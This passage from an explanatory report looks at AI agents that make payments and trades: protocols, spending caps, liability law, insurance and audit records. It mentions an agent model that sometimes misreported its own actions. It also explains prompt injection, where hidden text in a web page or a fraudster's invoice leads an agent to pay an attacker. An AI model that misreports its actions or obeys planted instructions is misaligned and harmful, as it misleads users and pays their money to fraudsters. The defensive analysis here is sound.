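The protocol is still at an early stage. Mao and colleagues described it in early 2026 as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, is a pre-release. The sample shopping agents in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* use simulated payment providers, so they don't show how well the checks work with real money.

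### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 so that people could buy products inside ChatGPT. When the shopper confirms an order, the retailer receives a payment token that works only for that retailer, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The token enforces a tight limit on the payment, but the protocol was originally designed for shoppers who are present at the purchase, not those who set conditions in advance.

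Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets a genuine shopping agent sign its requests so that retailers, which block a lot of automated traffic, can recognise it. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show whether the user wanted the purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens tied to a particular agent. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records what the user approved.

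These schemes overlap, and the companies behind them are trying to make them work together. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop both schemes. In September, McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported that the three companies were working to make their protocols compatible.

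*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, was developing a way for banks and retailers to see what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. Banks and retailers don't routinely exchange this information today. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advised merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. In late November, AI companies were reportedly still working on common protocols, according to *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026).

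The runner therefore can't assume that every shop will check her conditions. A simpler option is to give the agent a separate prepaid card with £200 on it. The card can't ensure that the agent buys the right shoe size, but it works almost anywhere and generally limits the agent's spending to the balance. It protects her only if the agent can't also use the credit card saved in her browser.

### Caps per payment and per period

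An approval threshold applies to each payment separately. Suppose a user requires her agent to ask before making any payment of £50 or more, and a seller's misleading page leads the agent to make twenty payments of £49. The table compares what happens with the threshold alone and with the threshold plus a weekly cap of £200.

| £49 payment | Total attempted | With only the £50 threshold | With a £200 weekly cap as well |
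|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | £49 | Goes through | Goes through |
| 4th | £196 | Goes through | Goes through |
| 5th | £245 | Goes through | Declined |
| 20th | £980 | Goes through | Declined |

The agent spends £980 without the £200 cap and £196 with it. The threshold is still useful, because without it the agent could spend the whole £200 on one bad purchase without asking.

The cap resets every week, so an agent that nobody is watching could still spend £980 over five weeks. The user therefore also needs an expiry date or a limit on the number of payments. If *m* is the largest payment allowed, *n* the number of payments, *C* the weekly cap and *k* the number of weeks before expiry, the most the agent can spend is

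the smaller of n × m and k × C.

With ten payments of at most £49 and five weeks at £200, the limit is £490.

The software also has to count payments that haven't finished. If the agent sends five £49 payments at once and the software compares each with the total already paid, it will let all five through. The software needs to set aside the money for each payment before it checks the next. Dakota, a payments company, counts scheduled payments toward an agent's budget for the same reason.

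### Approved payees and expiry dates

A list of approved payees prevents an agent from paying a fake shop or a fraudster's bank account. The list is less useful if it includes a marketplace with thousands of sellers. An approved supermarket might also sell gift cards, which a thief can spend elsewhere, so a payee list works better alongside a list of products.

The list can also weaken a cap. If an agent may spend £200 a week at *each* approved shop, adding three shops to a list of two raises the possible total from £400 to £1,000. Dakota's documentation therefore requires an overall cap before a customer can add a payee, but allows removals at any time because they can only reduce what the agent spends.

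An expiry date stops the agent from acting on an instruction that is no longer needed. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last an hour. Waiting for a price to drop takes longer, so the runner's mandate lasts from Monday to Friday, which leaves more time for an error to occur.

The expiry of an agent's mandate doesn't cancel a contract the agent has already made. If the agent accepts a free trial on Wednesday and its mandate ends on Friday, the monthly charges may start after that. The runner needs a card that blocks repeat payments, or a separate limit on subscriptions.

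### Delaying a payment or asking again

A short delay before an irreversible payment leaves time to cancel it. For example, the agent could choose the £600 hotel room, message the guest and pay 24 hours later unless she cancels. UK banks can already hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

A delay protects her less than asking her does, because the payment goes ahead if she doesn't see the message. Assume, as before, that she would object to 5% of bookings and catch 80% of those if she looked. If there is a 70% chance that she looks within the day, the delay saves an average of £16.80 per booking (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.8 × £600), compared with £24 if the agent waits for a yes. But with a delay, she doesn't have to reply about the bookings she likes. Either way, someone else may take the room while the agent waits.

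A fresh confirmation protects her only if it covers the exact payment. UK and EU rules already require this for many online payments, where the customer's approval must be specific to the amount and the payee and becomes invalid if either changes. When an agent is buying, the confirmation screen should also take its details from the retailer's signed record instead of the agent's summary. Otherwise, an agent that misreports its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, could get her to approve something different from what she read.

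### Revocation and independent checks

Revocation takes back the agent's authority before its mandate expires. The user should be able to revoke a mandate through her bank or wallet, because a button in the agent's app may not work if the agent has gone wrong. AP2's documentation recommends that shopping agents let users manage active mandates, but leaves other companies to decide whether wallets should offer this too.

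Denton argues that withdrawing access to payment systems could work as an off-switch for agents in general, since most useful economic activity depends on a few banks and card networks. He acknowledges that agents could hold cryptocurrency instead, though they would usually still need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money. An off-switch doesn't bring back money the agent has already spent.

In an independent check, something other than the agent decides whether a payment meets the mandate. The checker can be simple software or a second model, like the evidence checker that Shimizu and colleagues tested. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent chooses badly 5% of the time and the checker misses one bad choice in five, bad choices get through 1% of the time. If the same false product page misleads both, nearly all of the 5% could get through. Software that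 compares the price with a cap doesn't have this weakness, because the product description doesn't affect the comparison.

### Trading limits before and after an order

Stockbrokers have used external limits for years because a faulty trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and likely duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks, so a customer's trading program can't turn them off.

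The EU's algorithmic trading rules under MiFID II are more detailed. An investment firm's systems must check the price, value and number of shares in each order before sending it, and must limit how many messages the trading program sends. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the trading system must switch off until a designated staff member restarts it. This is like requiring an agent to get fresh confirmation after every tenth purchase.

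Firms also need a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. Real-time monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and exchanges need their own controls to reject orders outside set limits.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Without effective limits in place, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. It had installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server, the new orders activated old code that Knight had stopped using years earlier.

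The old code split a customer's order into many smaller ones. It was supposed to stop once the customer had enough shares, but Knight had since moved the part that kept count, so the code kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

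As with the £49 payments, a limit on the size of each order wouldn't have been enough, because the loss came from a huge number of small ones. A limit on the total would have helped. If losses had been in proportion to the positions, stopping at $100 million would have cut the loss to about $7 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the internal account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected this limit to the system that sent orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades, and staff had to notice any problems themselves. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't treat them as warnings.

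Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old code too. Stopping all orders before looking for the cause would have been safer.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight made the loss, but it didn't prevent it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 in its first case under the rule. To find out whether a limit works, a firm has to send test orders that should fail and check that its systems reject them.

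### Limits for the £6,000 trade

A broker's checks protect the broker and the market more than the individual client. A broker may accept a £30,000 order from an investor with £60,000 in her account, even though she wanted her agent to move only £6,000. Her own mandate should be much narrower, and could allow only the two funds she has chosen, at most £6,500 per order, one rebalancing a month and no borrowing. The broker's software would have to enforce these limits.

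Stopping a trade halfway can also be costly. If the investor revokes the agent's authority after it has sold £6,000 of Fund A but before it buys Fund B, she is left holding cash. If Fund B then rises by 2%, she misses a gain of £120. The broker should therefore ask her whether to complete the purchase, instead of just cancelling it.

### What a misled agent can still do

An attacker can steal an agent's money without a password by putting text on a web page or in an email that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. This is called *prompt injection*, and Google describes telling a user's commands apart from such text as a critical challenge for agents. The AP2 protocol's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and treats every AI model in a transaction as a potential attacker.

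Their aim is therefore to limit the damage. Suppose the runner's mandate lets her agent spend up to £65 per payment and £200 in total, at three approved shops, until Friday. The table shows what she could lose if someone misleads the agent or it makes a mistake.

| What goes wrong | What limits the loss | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay £600 instead of £60 | Cap per payment | Nothing, because the payment fails |
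| A fake shop offers her a pair for £40 | Approved payees | Nothing, because the payment fails |
| The agent buys the same £49 pair again and again | Total cap | £196 |
| It pays £64 for a pair that another approved shop sells for £45 | Nothing before the full £65 | £19 |
| It buys a final-sale pair that hurts her feet | Cap per payment | £65 |
| It gives her home address to a fraudster | No payment control | No fixed limit |

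Payment controls can't distinguish a good £64 purchase from a bad one. An attacker who knows the limits can stay within them, for example by steering agents toward overpriced shoes at an approved shop. Comparing prices across shops or checking the evidence for each purchase could prevent some of these attacks.

A cap on the agent's card also wouldn't limit the £60,000 pension transfer, because the money goes directly from one pension scheme to another. The effective control is at the old scheme. Before it pays out, it must by law check that the saver has taken regulated advice, even if an agent has filled in every form correctly.

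## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions or is deceived?

Payment controls limit how much an agent can lose, but somebody still has to pay for the mistakes that get through. Suppose a £600 hotel booking goes wrong. The guest may have given the agent the wrong weekend, and the agent booked it. She may have asked for 12 June, and the agent booked 12 July. She may have allowed only refundable rooms, and the agent, finding none, booked a non-refundable one. Or the agent may have paid a fake booking site. She loses £600 in all four cases, but her chance of getting it back varies a lot.

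Five parties could bear the loss: the guest, her bank, the hotel, the agent's provider (the company that offers her the agent) and the developer of the underlying model. The last two are sometimes the same company.

| What happened | Who usually bears the loss at first | Who might have to reimburse them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeyed a bad instruction | The guest | Nobody, unless the provider had promised to check for such mistakes |
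| It misread a good instruction | The guest, because the bank and the hotel received a valid order | The provider |
| It exceeded its mandate | Usually the guest, or the hotel if she wins a card dispute | The provider, or a bank or wallet that had agreed to enforce the limit |
| A fraudster deceived it | The guest or the banks, depending on the country and the payment method | The fraudster, if anyone can find them, and perhaps the provider |

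The middle column matters most for small sums, because few people will go to court over £600.

### When US law treats a payment as authorised

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If a thief uses her card and she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50.

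An exception covers anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" her access device, such as a card or passcode. That person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable if a relative or colleague given the device spends more than she allowed.

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority exists when a principal's own conduct reasonably leads a seller to believe that somebody may act for her. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate spent about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court refused to apply the $50 limit because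 the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers commercial payment orders and wires. A court would normally take two steps:

1. It asks whether the customer authorised the order or whether agency law binds her to it.
2. If neither is true, it asks whether the bank and the customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and whether the bank followed it in good faith. If so, the customer usually bears the loss even though nobody authorised the payment.

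A customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from someone she had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source she controlled. A company whose own agent sent the payment with the company's credentials will struggle to prove either point. But the bank has to comply with any written agreement that restricts which orders it accepts, so a $1,000 limit can protect the company if it is in that agreement, though probably not if it is only in the agent's prompt.

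### Is the user always bound?

Lawyers writing on Mondaq consider the law between a user and her bank largely settled. They say a user who gives her credentials to a human or an AI agent is responsible for what follows, unless she had told the bank that she revoked the agent's authority or the bank broke its own security procedures. They are probably right about a user who types her bank password into an agent. But no court has ruled on how Regulation E applies to AI agents, according to an unsigned briefing on State of AI, and there are at least three reasons for doubt.

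Regulation E's exception concerns a "person", meaning a human or an organisation, who received the access device. A bank could argue that the agent is a tool, like a browser, so the consumer started the transfer herself, or that the agent's provider is the person who received the device. But if the provider holds only a token limited to $65, the consumer can reply that she never gave it access to $600. Her argument is stronger if her bank set the limit and then failed to enforce it.

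Apparent authority also depends on what the seller could reasonably believe. A shop that receives a card number knows nothing about the cardholder's private instructions. But if it receives a signed mandate with a $65 maximum and accepts a $180 order, it has little reason to think the agent had authority. Signed mandates could therefore move some losses from users to sellers, even when the technical check fails.

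The third doubt is whether the user benefited, and this works against her. If the agent overspends on shoes and she keeps them, her bank can say that she benefited.

Cancelling the contract with the seller may be no easier. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to do so. The judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, since the program had no beliefs. That test is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer can't predict each purchase.

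A user should assume that she is bound by her agent's payments unless the bank or the shop can check the limit she set.

### Claims against the provider and the developer

If the bank and the seller did nothing wrong, the guest's best claim is usually against the agent's provider. The hardest cases are those where her instructions left something out. The lawyers on Mondaq imagine an agent that books connecting flights an hour apart, although the passenger has to clear customs and recheck her bags in between. The ticket meets every condition she set, but she could argue that her instructions implied enough time to catch the second flight.

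In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to provide paid services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't contract out of this. The standard allows for some mistakes, so a provider whose agent books the wrong date once in 10,000 times might still defeat a claim. The protection for users of free assistants is less clear.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, has issued guidance for businesses that use AI agents. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law* explains that a business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. If a hotel's agent wrongly tells a guest that a room is refundable, the hotel can't blame the agent's supplier. The CMA can fine businesses up to 10% of their global turnover.

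A claim against the model's developer is harder, because the guest often has no contract with it. The EU's new product liability directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover the wasted £600.

The developer may still pay through its contract with the provider. Freshfields advises financial institutions to consider sharing risk with agent developers this way. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, such contracts may need to define when an agent acts on the consumer's behalf and set service levels for the model's behaviour as well as its availability.

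PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York went further at a banking conference in November, arguing that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes sense for clear overreach, because the provider, unlike the guest, can fix the agent. It is harder to justify when her instruction was ambiguous.

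### Authentication and consent in the UK

UK banks have to use *strong customer authentication* for many online payments. The bank checks at least two independent things: something the customer knows (such as a passcode), something she has (such as her phone), or something she is (such as her fingerprint). An agent has no fingerprint, which raises the question of how far the customer's own authentication can cover payments the agent makes later.

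Solicitors Journal describes three possible answers. The user could authenticate once and let the agent reuse a token based on that check. She could complete the checks when she sets up the agent. Or she could add a shop to her bank's list of trusted payees, after which payments to that shop need no further authentication. The trusted list suits an agent that reorders groceries from one supermarket, but not one that looks for the cheapest running shoes anywhere online.

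The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points to another route, payment initiation, which already has clear rules about who pays. The FCA supervises payment initiation firms, which start bank transfers with the customer's explicit consent. If one causes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from the firm. These firms must also carry professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. If an agent's provider became one, the user wouldn't have to work out whose software had failed.

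Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, which authentication alone doesn't prove. She can consent to a series of payments in advance. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. She usually bears at most £35 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

These rules are somewhat better for users than Regulation E. They contain no exception for people who were given the customer's card or passcode, and proof that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to show that the customer consented. But a court or the ombudsman could still find that the agent had apparent authority. If the customer gave an agent her passcode against the bank's terms, the bank could also argue that this was gross negligence.

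It is still unclear how the consent rules apply to an agent that acts in many contexts. Payment Expert (2026) noted this in March, when the FCA first listed payments by agents among its formal priorities.

One way to avoid the question is to have the payer confirm the payment. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes an agent that sets up regular donations to the food bank charity Trussell by Direct Debit. The donor talks to the agent but confirms the payment herself, so this is *act with approval*. The Direct Debit Guarantee entitles her to a full refund from her bank if someone collects the wrong amount, though it wouldn't compensate her for choosing the wrong charity. GoCardless concludes that bank payments suit agents better than cards, but it sells bank payments and tested its own product.

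### When the agent pays a fraudster

In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, the think tank RUSI (the Royal United Services Institute) gives a good example of the gap. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays.

Suppose the invoice is for £900. The owner could say the payment was unauthorised, because she consented to paying her supplier, not whoever the hidden text named. The bank would reply that she had authorised the agent to pay invoices.

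Her other option is the UK's scheme for *authorised push payment fraud*, in which someone tricks a customer into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, and the sending bank can deduct an excess of up to £100. On a £900 invoice, the owner would get back at least £800.

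However, the rules define these scams as ones in which a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades a *consumer*, and here the fraudster deceived only software. RUSI therefore warns that such a payment may not qualify for the first remedy, because it could count as authorised, or for the second, because no person was deceived.

The case for reimbursing her is strong. The scheme would normally have covered her if she had read the invoice and typed in the false details herself, and it is hard to see why she should lose £900 for delegating the same task. But the banks can fairly object that an agent might ignore a warning they would give a person before she pays, and that the provider of a badly protected agent would pay nothing under the current split. Parliament or the regulator could solve this by making the provider pay a share.

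English case law may also help the owner. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court said that a bank must make inquiries before acting on an agent's instruction if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an attempt to defraud the customer. The court held that a bank doesn't have to question valid instructions that come directly from its customer, as they did in that case, where a couple had sent £700,000 to fraudsters. The judges had human agents in mind, so it isn't clear that the duty to inquire extends to software agents.

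The user may be better protected if the agent gives a fraudster her card number and he makes the payment. The fraudster never had any authority, so the payment is probably unauthorised in both countries. The commentary on Regulation E covers access devices that someone obtained from the consumer by fraud. She could therefore lose $50 or less if the agent leaks her card number, but the full amount if the agent sends the payment.

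The UK scheme doesn't cover card payments, so the runner must rely on a chargeback if her agent pays a fake shoe shop by card. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website closed in 2026, fraudsters set up copies, and a scam-checking service found some of them in ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions.

The United States has no general equivalent of the UK scheme. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, acknowledges that newer frauds have exposed gaps in the law behind Regulation E and expects agents to expose more of them. Its members would probably pay for much of any wider protection.

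### New rules in the EU and the UK

EU law on consent and strong authentication is much like the UK's, because both come from the same 2015 directive. The EU has no general reimbursement scheme for scams, but in November 2025 its negotiators provisionally agreed on a new payments regulation and directive. Banks would have to refund customers who paid a fraudster posing as their bank, provided the customers reported the fraud to the police. Online platforms that had been told about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks. Neither rule clearly covers an agent misled by hidden text on a supplier's invoice.

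The UK Treasury still called the EU agreement provisional in July 2026, when it published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). The consultation acknowledges that UK payment law predates AI, and asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents. The Treasury has already committed to letting the FCA replace the authentication rules with ones that focus more on outcomes. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters.

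On the same day as the consultation, the government published the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which calls for a "trust framework" for payments by agents. It would have three parts:

- legal rules and dispute procedures that make clear who is accountable when an agent transacts;
- "Know Your Agent" standards for identifying and verifying agents;
- shared technical standards for authentication between machines.

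The plan is a list of recommendations, some addressed to the Treasury, so it isn't yet government policy. Industry would develop the standards first, and the government would change the law "where appropriate". Industry could well produce the identity and authentication standards, but it is less likely to settle liability, because banks, shops and AI companies each have a reason to want somebody else to pay. The trade body UK Finance (2025) also found liability for agents unclear, but warned against premature regulation. Until the rules change, much of the risk stays with users.

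### Should firms accept agents' payments at all?

The FCA became more specific during the autumn. In October, it joined the CMA and the regulators for data protection and communications in a statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The four sent a joint letter to ministers in November. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators want businesses to consider who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right.

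On 24 November, the FCA published guidance for firms that deploy agents or have customers who use them. The Paypers reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asked them to consider whether it is appropriate to accept payments that an AI agent instructs or that come from a wallet it controls, and what liabilities this could create.

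The FCA hasn't banned such payments, but a cautious bank could treat the question as a reason to refuse them all. In May, Freshfields had asked whether the FCA's Consumer Duty might instead require firms to accommodate autonomous payments for customers who want them. The duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Deciding by type of payment would be sensible. A bank could accept a £58 payment from a registered agent whose £65 limit it can check, and refuse an agent's request to send £60,000 to a new payee.

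In the guidance, the FCA also warns technology companies that they can't avoid regulation by calling themselves technology providers if their agents provide payment services, financial advice or credit broking. On the day the FCA published it, Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK without some of its American features. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that the UK version can shop and renew car insurance but can't see bank balances or give personalised financial guidance. Meta wants to add connections to UK banks once it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs.

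### A regulated manager and a general-purpose assistant

Protection for the same £6,000 rebalancing trade can differ greatly depending on who provides the agent. If an FCA-authorised manager's software sells the wrong fund and costs the client £600, she can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if she accepts it. She can also sue if the firm broke certain FCA rules. If the firm has collapsed, a compensation scheme may pay up to £85,000. None of this protects her if the fund was suitable and fell in value.

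The firm can't pass this responsibility on to its AI supplier. Under the November guidance, the senior managers responsible should take reasonable steps to understand the risks and provide effective oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA can fine firms that break its rules and ban individuals from regulated work.

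A general-purpose assistant may be outside this system. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* warns that consumers who get bad results from such tools have no protection, recourse or redress. This is slightly overstated, since ordinary contract and consumer law still apply. If the provider carried on a regulated activity without authorisation, UK law also generally lets the customer recover her money and claim compensation for her loss. But she might have to prove this in court, without an ombudsman's help.

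Whether an assistant needs authorisation under current UK law depends on what it does. This table gives the likely answers, though the details of each service could change them.

| What the assistant does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Explains what rebalancing means | Usually outside regulation |
| Tells her to move £6,000 from Fund A to Fund B | Probably regulated advice |
| Prepares and sends the order after she approves it | Possibly regulated as arranging a deal |
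| Chooses and makes trades at its own discretion | Probably regulated as managing investments |

Legal 500 reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October that the boundary might eventually need to change for tools that give general information, but that Parliament would have to be involved. Mills had asked for a review, within six months, of how people use general-purpose AI for savings, investments and pensions, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*.

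An authorised firm that could owe the client £600 has good reason to make its agent ask questions and stop, whereas a provider that expects to owe nothing can offer an agent that asks fewer questions. People who dislike interruptions may therefore choose the agent that gives them the least protection.

### Network rules, guarantees, insurance and escrow

Private arrangements can fill some of these gaps. Visa requires the provider of a shopping agent to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what she delegated and keep records. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, following these rules probably protects the provider from Visa's fines, but the user can still claim that the provider broke its contract or exceeded the authority she gave it.

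Sellers carry much of the remaining risk on card payments. A buyer who merely dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to claim she never accepted the goods, and a shop with too many disputes can lose its card processing. Large retailers can make an agent's provider accept this risk by contract, but small ones usually can't.

In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card issuer jointly liable if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents what it is selling. The protection covers items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. It would help the guest if the hotel cancelled her £600 room, but not if her agent chose the wrong date. She could also lose the protection if the agent's provider takes her money and pays the hotel from its own account, because the law requires a link between the card issuer and the seller.

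A guarantee that covers the agent's own mistakes, like the American Express promise, deals with the problem more directly. The provider could offer one itself and buy insurance to pay the claims. With the earlier assumptions (a 5% chance of a bad booking and a guest who catches 80% of them when asked), covering a £600 booking costs at least £30 if the agent never asks and £6 if it does. Asking costs only 50p, so insurance is a poor substitute for it, but insurance could cover the remaining £6 of expected loss.

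A faulty update could also cause many claims at once. If an agent booked the wrong dates for 100,000 guests, the loss could be £60 million in a day, so an insurer would probably cap its total payout. Some policies cover less than they appear to. Armilla, which launched cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, insures companies against their AI tools performing worse than initially expected, so its policy might never cover losses from an agent that had always made mistakes in 5% of bookings.

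Escrow works better against fake sellers. A third party holds the buyer's money and releases it when the goods arrive, which is how Alipay began in 2004. If the guest's £600 stays in escrow until check-in, a non-existent hotel never gets paid. A real hotel has to wait for its money, though, and at 8% interest a 30-day wait costs it about £4. Escrow is little use for the rebalancing trade because it can't stop the price from moving.

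### Who stays careful?

People who don't bear a loss have less reason to prevent it, which economists call *moral hazard*. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the costs of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For an agent's mistakes, this is often more than one party. If an agent books the wrong date, the guest can easily spot the error, but only the provider can stop its agent from misreading dates.

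Full cover removes her financial reason to check the booking. Suppose instead that she pays an excess, the first part of any loss. Under the act-or-ask rule, with the same values as before, reading the confirmation is worth her time if she stands to lose more than £12.50. An excess of £20 would therefore give her enough reason to read it, and the guarantee would cover the other £580. A fixed excess is harder on people with little money, and under the UK's fraud scheme banks can't apply one to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

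The provider also needs an incentive to reduce errors. Suppose it could cut the agent's error rate from 5% to 2.5% by spending £1 more on each booking. If the guest still catches 80% of mistakes, the improvement prevents an average loss of £3 per booking. A provider that pays everything above a £20 excess saves £2.90 and should spend the £1. If the card issuer pays instead, the provider saves nothing, so the issuer would have to charge the provider for claims or stop covering agents that make too many mistakes.

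Reputation may help, since 60% of consumers in a survey that Lewis Silkin cites said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. But people often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and they can't leave over mistakes they never notice, such as overpaying for a pair of shoes.

A liable provider may also make its agent ask too many questions, because it loses nothing when customers spend time answering them. It could instead let the guest choose between paying more for cover on bookings the agent makes alone and paying less on those she confirms.

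## What must be recorded, and when should an agent's authority be raised or lowered?

Many disputes over a bad booking depend on who can prove what happened. If the guest says she asked for 12 June and the provider says she asked for 12 July, neither can prove it without a record. An *audit trail* is the retained record that lets a later reviewer establish what the agent did, on what authority and on what evidence. It also helps the reviewer judge whether the agent has earned more authority or should have less.

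### The record of one purchase and one trade

The table lists what to record about the £58 shoes that the runner's agent bought on its own under Monday's mandate, and about a £6,000 rebalancing trade.

| Entry | Shoes | Trade | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Size 7, at most £65, free returns, by Friday | Two named funds, at most £6,500 per order, no borrowing | Whether the agent had authority at that moment |
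| Model and software version | Model release, settings, instructions | The same, plus the rebalancing formula | Which system decided, and whether it has changed since |
| Data seen | Product page and return terms, as they stood on Wednesday | Holdings, prices and tax position, with times | Whether the agent lacked a fact, or had it and ignored it |
| Options rejected | A £52 pair with paid returns | A smaller trade, or no trade | Whether it compared alternatives |
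| Checks passed | Price cap, product code, approved shop | Order limit, monthly limit | Whether the outside controls worked |
| Confirmation | None needed under the mandate | None needed, or the exact screen the client approved | What the principal agreed to |
| Execution | Signed receipt and amount charged | Time, price, units and fees | Whether the result matches the order |
| Outcome | Whether the shoes arrived, fitted or went back | The mix of assets afterwards | Whether to count the action as a mistake |

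Suppose the shop charges the runner £8 to return the shoes. If the saved page listed free returns, the shop has broken its terms. If it listed the charge, the agent missed or ignored it. The live page isn't enough to tell which happened, because the shop may have edited it since Wednesday.

Reviewers need the list of options the agent rejected, though developers may want to delete it to save space. If the agent paid £64 for a pair that another approved shop sold for £45, the receipt won't show a problem, and the reviewer will need the list to find out whether the agent saw the cheaper pair.

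The agent shouldn't be the only one writing this record, and it shouldn't be able to edit it. The wallet can log the checks, the retailer can sign the basket and the broker can report the trade. For a shoe purchase, keeping the record until the return and chargeback periods end is probably enough. UK firms generally have to keep records of investment services for at least five years, and by then the AI company may have retired the model.

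### Why the agent's own explanation isn't enough

If a reviewer asks an agent why it bought a pair of shoes, the language model writes its answer after the event, and nothing guarantees that the answer describes what caused the choice. Han put 32 financial cases to Claude Opus 5 in a total of 960 runs, and the model gave its usual answer in all but one. In that run, it referred a clear credit approval for further review, citing a single delinquency. The reason sounds sensible, but it doesn't explain why the model ignored the same delinquency in every other run of that case.

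An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can test it. If the agent says it rejected a pair because of an £8 return charge, she can rerun the same version of the agent on the saved page with the charge removed. If the agent still rejects the pair in most runs, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

Customers need a shorter explanation. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA is concerned about firms that give technical explanations consumers can't understand. The runner mainly needs to know what the agent bought, which of her conditions it checked and how to return the shoes.

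### The verifiability gap

Han calls the shortfall between the evidence that delegated authority requires and the evidence retained the *verifiability gap*. In simplified notation,

G = max(0, ρ(A) − V),

where A is the authority the agent used, ρ(A) is the evidence a reviewer needs to justify it, and V is the evidence the firm can still produce. The required evidence depends on who is asking, since a regulator will usually want more than a shopper checking a receipt. V depends on *explainability* (whether the record faithfully links the inputs to the action) and *reproducibility* (whether a reviewer can reconstruct the process).

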